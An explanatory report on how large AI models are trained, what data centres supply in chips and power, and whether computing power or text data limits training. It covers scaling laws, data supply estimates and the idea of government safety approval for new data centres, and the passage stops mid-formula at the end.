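# Computing power as the limit on training large AI models, and government approval of new data centres

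## How large AI models are trained and what a data centre provides

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chatbots and coding tools on these models. The broader term is foundation model, which means an AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Training one takes so much arithmetic that thousands of specialised chips work in parallel for weeks or months, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city.

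In AI, "compute" means both computing power and the total amount of calculation a task uses. Many researchers hold that compute, more than data, limits who can train a foundation model and how far the training can go. Some conclude that governments could oversee AI by requiring approval for large new data centres and then checking what their chips are used for. The case for approval would be much weaker if compute were not the limit, which is mostly a technical question. Even if compute is the limit, whether approval would give governments a workable way to oversee AI is a separate and mostly political question.

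### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that are set during training. Most of them are stored in large tables called matrices. To process a text, software cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a row of numbers. The model multiplies that row by one matrix after another to produce a probability for every token that could come next.

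In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes trillions of tokens of text and other data, much of it from the internet. At each position, it assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The error at that position, called the loss, is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over eight tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 8 and a loss of about 2.1. After each batch of text, the training software works backwards through the matrices to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

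Pretraining loss is a useful number to developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and says that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The fitted formulas behind such forecasts are scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its parameters, data and compute.)

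The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to problems, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader might be another model, or a program that runs code the model has written. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

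When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. Developers have since made more use of reinforcement learning, synthetic data generated by models, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. All of these can require a lot of compute, so a figure for pretraining alone may now understate the compute used to develop a model.

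Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question.

### Six operations per parameter per token

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is measured as a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two units look alike in print, and people often confuse them.

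The total number of operations in a training run can be calculated by counting those that involve a single parameter, w, for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, a chip multiplies w by an incoming number x and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the chip starts from a number g, which measures how much the loss would change if that total changed. It multiplies g by w and adds the product to a total for the layer before, so that the correction can continue to earlier layers. It also multiplies g by x to find how w should change, and adds that product to the sum over the other tokens. These four operations bring the count to six per parameter for each token.

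*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on foundation models for Earth observation, carries out the same derivation for a whole layer of n parameters and gets 2n FLOP forward, 2n for the signal to the layer before and 2n for the parameters' own corrections. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, then:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) credits the rule to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), got the factor of six by counting one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, then tripling the result to include the backward pass.

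The count is approximate because it leaves out part of the attention step, in which the model compares tokens with one another and the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Misreading N can cause a larger error. Some large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. For these, N has to be the number of active parameters, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines it. NVIDIA, the chip maker, illustrates its newest system with a mixture-of-experts model of 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^27 FLOP, but if one in twenty were active, the correct figure would be 3 × 10^26.

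Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token than the usual 6 FLOP per parameter. In the method that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* examines, the model generates an answer and a reference model then computes how probable that answer was. Each step takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the update takes the usual 6. With a reference model of the same size, the total is about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token of each answer, and the model generates a group of answers to every problem. Inference takes the least computation per token, 2 FLOP per parameter, because it needs only the forward pass.

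### A worked example

For a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is a large training run, but well short of the largest. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about twenty times as much. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to company statements relayed on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

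Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and that the run achieves 40% of this. Ten thousand chips then deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and the run takes 6 million seconds, or 69 days. If each chip and the equipment around it draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run draws 14 megawatts.

These assumptions fit NVIDIA's H100, a chip released in 2022. NVIDIA (2024) lists its speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, as 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second. This is almost double the figure above because it assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. The training in this example doesn't skip any multiplications, so the relevant speed is half the listed one, about 990 teraFLOP per second, which is very close to 10^15 FLOP per second.

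The 40% utilisation figure is less certain. Utilisation falls when chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and when hardware fails during a run. Published figures are scarce. An Epoch AI study of why training compute has grown had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. The example run would take 93 days at 30% utilisation and 56 days at 50%.

The power figure depends on how much of the building one counts. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the figure per chip at 1,275 watts for its share of a whole server, and about 1,453 watts with network switches and other computing equipment included. So 14 megawatts is about right for the computing equipment, but cooling and electrical losses add to that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical ratio of total site power to computing power of around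 1.3, which brings the site's demand to about 19 megawatts.

The time and power needed depend heavily on the chip. Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that NVIDIA's Rubin was already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by July 2026. NVIDIA rates it at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, this time without sparsity, and says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of them, or 2.5 kilowatts each. Ten thousand Rubins would finish the example in 17 days on 25 megawatts, while 2,500 would take the original 69 days on about 6 megawatts. Developers could cut the time further by training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster. At Rubin's 8-bit speed of 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the 10,000 chips would need four days if utilisation did not fall.

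The same figures give a general conversion from megawatts to chips to FLOP, using 16-bit speeds, 40% utilisation and power for the whole site:

| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Site power per chip | 1.9 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Chips per megawatt | about 530 | 400 |
| FLOP per megawatt per day | 1.8 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Time for the example on 10,000 chips | 69 days | 17 days |
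| Time for the example on a 1-gigawatt site | 32 hours | 10 hours |

A megawatt of Rubins performs three times as much computation as a megawatt of H100s, so replacing a site's chips can change its compute even if its power rating stays the same. The bottom row is based on the optimistic assumption that one job could use an entire gigawatt site as efficiently as it uses 10,000 chips, but it shows how much larger the biggest sites now are than a run of this size requires.

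Epoch AI measures capacity in "H100 equivalents" based on chips' 8-bit speeds, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. A Rubin counts as nearly nine H100s on Epoch's measure, compared with four in the table.

### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a site built to house and power large numbers of AI chips. It supplies far more power to each room than an ordinary data centre does, and it connects the chips with much faster links.

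The chips are tightly linked because no single chip can hold a large model. At two bytes each, the example's 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, and training also needs memory for gradients and other working numbers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. The software therefore has to spread the model over many chips, which exchange partial results throughout the run. In NVIDIA's current design, 72 Rubin chips share one rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Each chip can exchange 3 terabytes per second with the others in its rack and 0.45 terabytes per second with the network outside. A cluster is a set of chips connected closely enough to work on one job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart, but adds that developers usually concentrate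 AI clusters in large data centres because communication over distance is inefficient.

Chips packed into a rack produce a lot of heat. According to Epoch AI, the processors in a rack of the previous generation use over 100 kilowatts, while racks in data centres that do other work commonly use 10. Air cannot remove that much heat efficiently, so pumps push liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and large chillers outside expel it. Electricity comes from the grid, from power plants on the site (often gas turbines), or from both, with diesel generators as backup. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which is planned to draw about a gigawatt, is due to start on gas and connect to the grid later.

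Epoch AI has counted 96 AI data centres, whose computing equipment has a combined power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. Average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going on computing hardware and the rest on the land, building, cooling and electrical plant.

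### Who owns the chips, and what they run

The company that trains a model often owns neither the building nor the chips. Epoch AI finds that cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers in 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (the new name for Musk's AI business) are parts of larger companies, which allocate capacity to them.

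The company that owns a site's chips can differ from the companies that use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user at a site still under construction. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a site with the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s, where SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares them with its rival Anthropic, the coding software company Cursor and the AI developer Reflection.

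Tenants run several kinds of workload, or job, on a data centre's chips: full-scale training, experiments, and inference for customers. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers try out methods before they commit to a full run. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its filing to sell shares to the public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the money went to research and development and, by estimate, less than a third to serving customers.

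One site can host all of this because the arithmetic is the same. Inference is the forward pass of training without the backward pass, on the same matrices, so a chip that does one can do the other. Some hardware is more specialised (NVIDIA sells an add-on rack to speed up inference), but NVIDIA markets the Rubin system for every phase from pretraining to serving AI agents. The uses don't need separate locations either. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Epoch AI points out that a remote site can therefore serve customers well.

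Owners also have a commercial reason to use the same chips for training and inference, since chips are their largest expense and they lose money on every idle hour. When a training run ends, the chips can serve customers the next day. For the model in the worked example, inference would use as much compute as the whole training run once the model had processed 60 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on. Reinforcement learning blurs the division further because the model learns from answers it generates, and generating answers is inference. A label such as "training centre" or "inference centre" therefore describes a site's current use more than its capabilities.

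### How long one takes to build

Among the sites in Epoch AI's 2025 database, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of capacity ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The Abilene site was expected to take about two years. Smaller sites can be built faster, and xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network takes another 150 days after a building gets its roof.

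Getting power to a data centre can take longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18–24 months for the shell in most American markets but an average wait of four years for power, a figure from the property firm JLL. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The two periods are probably measured from different starting points, and a builder who begins with on-site gas turbines, as at Abilene, doesn't have to wait for a grid connection to start operating.

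### Planning permission and safety approval

Data centre builders already need government consent. Epoch AI uses air-quality, water and building permits, along with satellite images, to estimate the size and growth rate of each American site it tracks. This report uses "planning permission" to mean all such ordinary consent to build, which depends on land, power, water and local effects.

These rules can affect a data centre considerably without mentioning AI. Under the US Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements, whatever its computers are used for. Gigawatt-scale diesel generators could emit that much in a few hours, which Epoch AI suggests is likely why operators keep diesel for emergencies.

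Safety approval is a separate government decision, required before a data centre is built, that depends on what AI work the centre will do and under what safeguards. A county that rejects a site over its water use, or welcomes one for its jobs and tax revenue, has not made a judgement about AI safety. Safety approval belongs to what researchers call compute governance, the use of computing power to steer AI. Sastry and colleagues discuss a dozen such mechanisms, including compulsory reports of training compute, an international register of AI chips, and joint control over risky training runs. Those three deal with existing chips or proposed computing jobs, whereas safety approval would require a decision earlier, before construction begins.

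When a data centre is up for approval, the applicant may be a construction company or a cloud provider with no models of its own. The eventual tenant may not have signed a lease, and the chips may not be on sale yet. A planning officer can judge a cooling plant from the drawings, but a site for training a frontier model could have the same drawings as one for answering customers' questions. An official deciding on safety would have to rely on the applicant's commitments about future use and some way of checking them once the chips were running.

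## The case that computing power, not data, limits training

Overseeing AI through its data centres makes sense only if chips are hard to get and developers cannot do without them. People who think compute limits training usually begin by comparing chips with text, the other main input to pretraining.

Pretraining text needs no human labels, because the right answer to each prediction is simply the next token in the document. A developer who wants software to recognise tumours has to pay doctors to mark up scans, whereas one who wants it to predict text can use almost anything that people have already written. Copying the text costs next to nothing. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list the web pages, books, news and code they drew on at DeepMind, and the whole collection takes up about 10.5 terabytes, little enough to fit on one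 hard drive. Many developers can also hold the same text at once. The chip maker Cerebras trained the models in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) on the Pile, a public collection that the developers of another family of models, Pythia, used too, and neither group left less for the other. (This is less true of private or licensed text, which a rival can't simply download.)

A chip that is training one company's model can't train another's at the same time, and somebody has to buy it, house it and supply it with power. Chinese developers can use much the same web data as American ones, but the Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

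So compute could well determine who can train a large model. Whether it also limits how far training can go depends on how much a model improves with more of each input, such as compute or data. Scaling laws measure this improvement.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models at OpenAI with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss fell along smooth curves. When text was plentiful and compute C was allocated optimally, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, so each doubling of compute cut it by a little over 3%. This gain was small, but the pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, which gave companies reason to expect that more compute would produce a better model.

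The same paper recommended spending most of any new compute on larger models. With compute C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens only as C^0.27, so a developer with a million times the compute would need only about 40 times the text. On those figures, hardly any developers would run short of data.

Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at a very different split. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best allocation in three ways. They first took models of fixed sizes and varied the length of training. They then fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each. Lastly, they fitted a single formula to the results:

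L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

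Using all three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should use roughly three times the parameters and three times the text. They attributed the earlier result partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters and which developers usually lower gradually over a run. The OpenAI team had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than a shorter run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length. This skewed the results towards larger models.

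DeepMind's researchers tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as their earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. The researchers could afford only this one comparison at that scale.

The formula's constants later turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a chart in the paper by reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. Their fit was:

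L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

One of the two causes was rounding, since shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the third term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other, which the original team confirmed, was a setting that made the fitting software stop before it had found the best values. The same setting had produced confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

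The correction makes a large difference to estimates of how much text a run needs. The faulty constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with Chinchilla itself and with the other two methods. *Cerebras-GPT* also found that 20 was close to the best ratio on the Pile. With the corrected constants, the formula shows where Gopher went wrong:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
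|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for finite model | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

The exponents are still somewhat uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOP and finds that the best number of tokens grows as C^0.43. A hundredfold increase in compute would then require about seven times as much text, rather than the ten times required if model size and text grew equally. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses the wider problem that quite different constants can fit the same runs about equally well.

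### How much text a run needs

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N². This gives N ≈ √(C/120) and D ≈ 20√(C/120).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
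| 10^28 | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10^28 | 15 trillion | 300 trillion |

The bottom row matches a common estimate of the stock of public text, about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For that much compute, the rule gives 41 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the stock, though any of the compute used for reinforcement learning needed no new text. A run would need 54 times as much compute to use all 300 trillion tokens. The compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a 54-fold increase takes two and a half years.

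Until developers reach that point, compute is what limits training. Suppose a developer has a compute budget of 10^26 FLOP and 18 trillion tokens of text. Another 100 trillion tokens of the same quality would not help, because training on them within the same budget would require a smaller model, and the loss would rise. More compute would lower the loss.

The formula suggests that more compute would still help even if the text ran out. If the budget rises from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP and the amount of text grows tenfold, the predicted loss falls from 1.880 to 1.845. If the text stays at 18 trillion tokens and all the extra compute goes into a larger model, the loss falls to 1.853, which is about three quarters of the improvement. But that model would have 91 trillion parameters and be extremely expensive to run, and making it even larger could not bring the loss below 1.847 without more text.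 These predictions also extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to derive the formula, which were thousands of times smaller.

### How practice has changed since

Developers no longer keep to 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises the compute used in training but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, so a company with many users is often better off training a smaller model on more text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's LLaMA-3 8B had roughly 1,900 tokens for each of its 8 billion parameters. Moderate departures from the rule reduce performance only slightly. A curve in *Cerebras-GPT*, estimated from the Chinchilla results, implies that a model trained at 200 tokens per parameter has a loss only about 3% higher than one trained at 20 with the same compute.

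This considerably weakens the argument from scaling laws. A training run that uses C FLOP and r tokens per parameter needs √(rC/6) tokens. At 200 tokens per parameter, developers would reach 300 trillion tokens at 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure. At LLaMA-3 8B's ratio of 1,900, they would reach it at 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. LLaMA-3 8B itself used only about 15 trillion tokens because it is a small model. A company that trained a very large model at that ratio would run out of text before it ran out of computing power.

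Reinforcement learning is a bigger change, and it mostly supports the case that compute is the limit. The model generates its own answers, so this stage uses a lot of compute without needing more data from the internet. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with the industry's turn to reinforcement learning.

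Over the same period, pretraining stopped growing as it had before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that each new GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. OpenAI broke with the trend after GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, disappointed many people in early 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the site he believed OpenAI had thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A chip shortage is an unlikely explanation for the change, since OpenAI had more chips than ever. It seems more likely that the company found a better use for its compute.

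Outsiders know little about the size of today's largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but marks the figure as speculative, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Anthropic's figure of 10^26 FLOP or less covers most of its 2026 models. As a reply to backslashN's post points out, it doesn't necessarily cover the largest, which may well have taken more.

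Developers have also increased training compute by training models for longer, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a run that lasts too long will produce a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks growth in training compute could slow after 2027 unless developers add more chips to compensate.

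### What holds back new compute

Under the 20-token rule, a training run would use up 300 trillion tokens at 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. At 16-bit speeds and 40% utilisation, a run of that size would occupy about five gigawatts of NVIDIA's Rubin chips for 100 days. That is a quarter of the capacity of all the AI data centres Epoch AI has counted, and the sites would cost around $170 billion at Epoch AI's average. Training with 8-bit numbers would need a little over one gigawatt if utilisation held up. The text, at about four bytes per token, would fit on about 50 large hard drives.

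Even a company with the money can't buy that capacity all at once. An AI chip depends on high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor, and on advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the two. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists both as bottlenecks, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the agency's findings, gives waits of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. These waits may not shorten soon, because manufacturers are reluctant to add much capacity in the short term.

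Builders who generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection often need the same scarce turbines. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation, but only 5.6 gigawatts of it is under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*.

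In *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), a chapter of its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, the IEA projects that, under governments' current policies, data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Late grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are slowing growth, according to Asianet Newsable's report on the outlook, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and the IEA doesn't expect all of them to go ahead.

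The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in grid connection queues worldwide. That total includes wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it is evidence of congested grids but doesn't measure how much computing capacity is waiting for power.

These bottlenecks haven't stopped rapid growth. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. However, the IEA expects supply chains to hold the industry back, so it has kept its projection of data centres' electricity demand in 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, despite the surge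 in investment.

Money is also a limit, though companies have so far kept finding more of it. Capital spending by five technology companies, mostly on data centres, now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

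The leading developers have grown faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they took all of it, they would have three to five times as much, which is about one year's growth at Anthropic's current rate. Epoch AI points out that once the top developers hold most of the world's compute, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can produce chips. That could slow progress even if investors were still willing to pay.

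### Experiments and customers need the same chips

The largest companies already have far more compute than any known training run has used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. If each delivered 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as in the worked example, together they could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight days.

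But no company can use its whole fleet that way, because the chips have other work to do. OpenAI's compute in 2025 went about equally to research and development and to inference for its customers. Within research and development, Epoch AI estimates that most of the 2024 total went on experiments, not on final training runs. (Anthropic has started to publish how it divides its own compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.)

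Experiments use so much compute because researchers can't tell which ideas work until they try them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models this by making software progress proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Ten times as much research labour, whether from people or AI systems, would then make progress only 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips stayed the same. The exponents are modelling assumptions, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it seems right that a laboratory full of AI researchers with good ideas would still need compute to test them.

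Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Many improvements in training methods bring little benefit at small scales and much more at large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who could run only the smaller test might drop the method. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, but finding them also takes compute, and some of them most benefit the companies that already have the most chips.

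A large site is therefore useful even to a developer with no plans for a record-breaking training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to train over 225 models of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. A company could use that capacity for hundreds of large experiments or for one much larger run.

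Training and serving customers require the same chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and Anthropic has sought more compute to meet rapidly rising demand for its models. Serving customers also brings in the revenue that pays for future chips, so diverting capacity to training is costly.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and developers' spending on it suggests that they agree. That spending is weaker evidence about pretraining, because a company that had run out of useful text would still want more chips for reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers. The evidence that compute limits AI development as a whole is considerably stronger than the evidence that compute, rather than text, limits the size of the next pretraining run. Tadepalli concludes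 that regulations restricting R&D compute look more promising, and these would have to cover a company's many experiments as well as its largest training run.

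## The case that data or better methods matter more

Some researchers who doubt that compute is the main limit point out that the world's stock of chips multiplies every year while its stock of human writing hardly grows. Others point to models that keep improving without much larger training runs. The difference matters for efforts to control AI through hardware, because a shortage of text would hold back every developer, including those with the most chips, whereas better methods would let developers with fewer chips catch up.

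### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they later revised with figures for 2024. They estimated that Google's search index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After simulating the uncertainty in each value, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

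Much of that text is junk. Other researchers had found that models did best when developers threw most of it away, so Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10–40% of the text left after removing duplicates would be useful. They also assumed that training on the same text more than once was equivalent to having three to five times as much. The two adjustments nearly cancel out. With 20% for quality and a factor of four for repetition, 510 trillion tokens become about 410 trillion, close to the paper's figure of around 400 trillion for the "effective" stock.

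That number represents roughly 100 trillion tokens of decent text, each used about four times, so treating it as the stock of text and then adding an allowance for repetition counts the repetition twice.

When Villalobos and colleagues revised their paper, the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens, and the typical size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. They averaged a projection of that trend with one based on available compute and 20 tokens per parameter. They forecast that a single training run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, and would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers trained on five times as many tokens per parameter, a run would use the whole stock a year earlier, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

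Known training runs are still well short of both figures. Our World in Data reports that the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database is now about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is about a fiftieth of the compute in the main forecast. On LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens in total. He worked backwards from prices and hardware, so the guess could be far off, but if he is right, about three quarters of the decent text would remain unused.

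*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) contains one of the strongest statements of the data view: "In the long run, compute will not be the bottleneck". Web text grows roughly linearly and training compute grows exponentially, so compute must eventually outgrow the supply of text. The paper adds that good code, mathematics, medical writing and text in most languages other than English are already very scarce. It seems right about the long-run trend, but it treats compute as effectively unbounded, on the grounds that developers can always add chips or train for longer. Over the next few years, supply bottlenecks and the limit on useful run length rule that out.

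Developers could look for more text on social media platforms and messaging apps, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. The text is also of lower quality and is split among rival companies. Paying people to write more would be impractical. Ten million people typing all day for a year would produce about 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even so, the researchers concluded that developers would probably get round the shortage through synthetic data, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each token.

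### Using the same text again

The easiest way to stretch a fixed supply of text is to train on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) ran a large set of controlled experiments with limited text and extended the Chinchilla formula to cover repeated passes, or epochs. At a fixed compute budget, up to about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but the value of further repetition declined. Mixing in computer code stretched the supply by another factor of two.

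Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and compared each with a model that had seen the same text once and with one that had spent the same compute on fresh text. They define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

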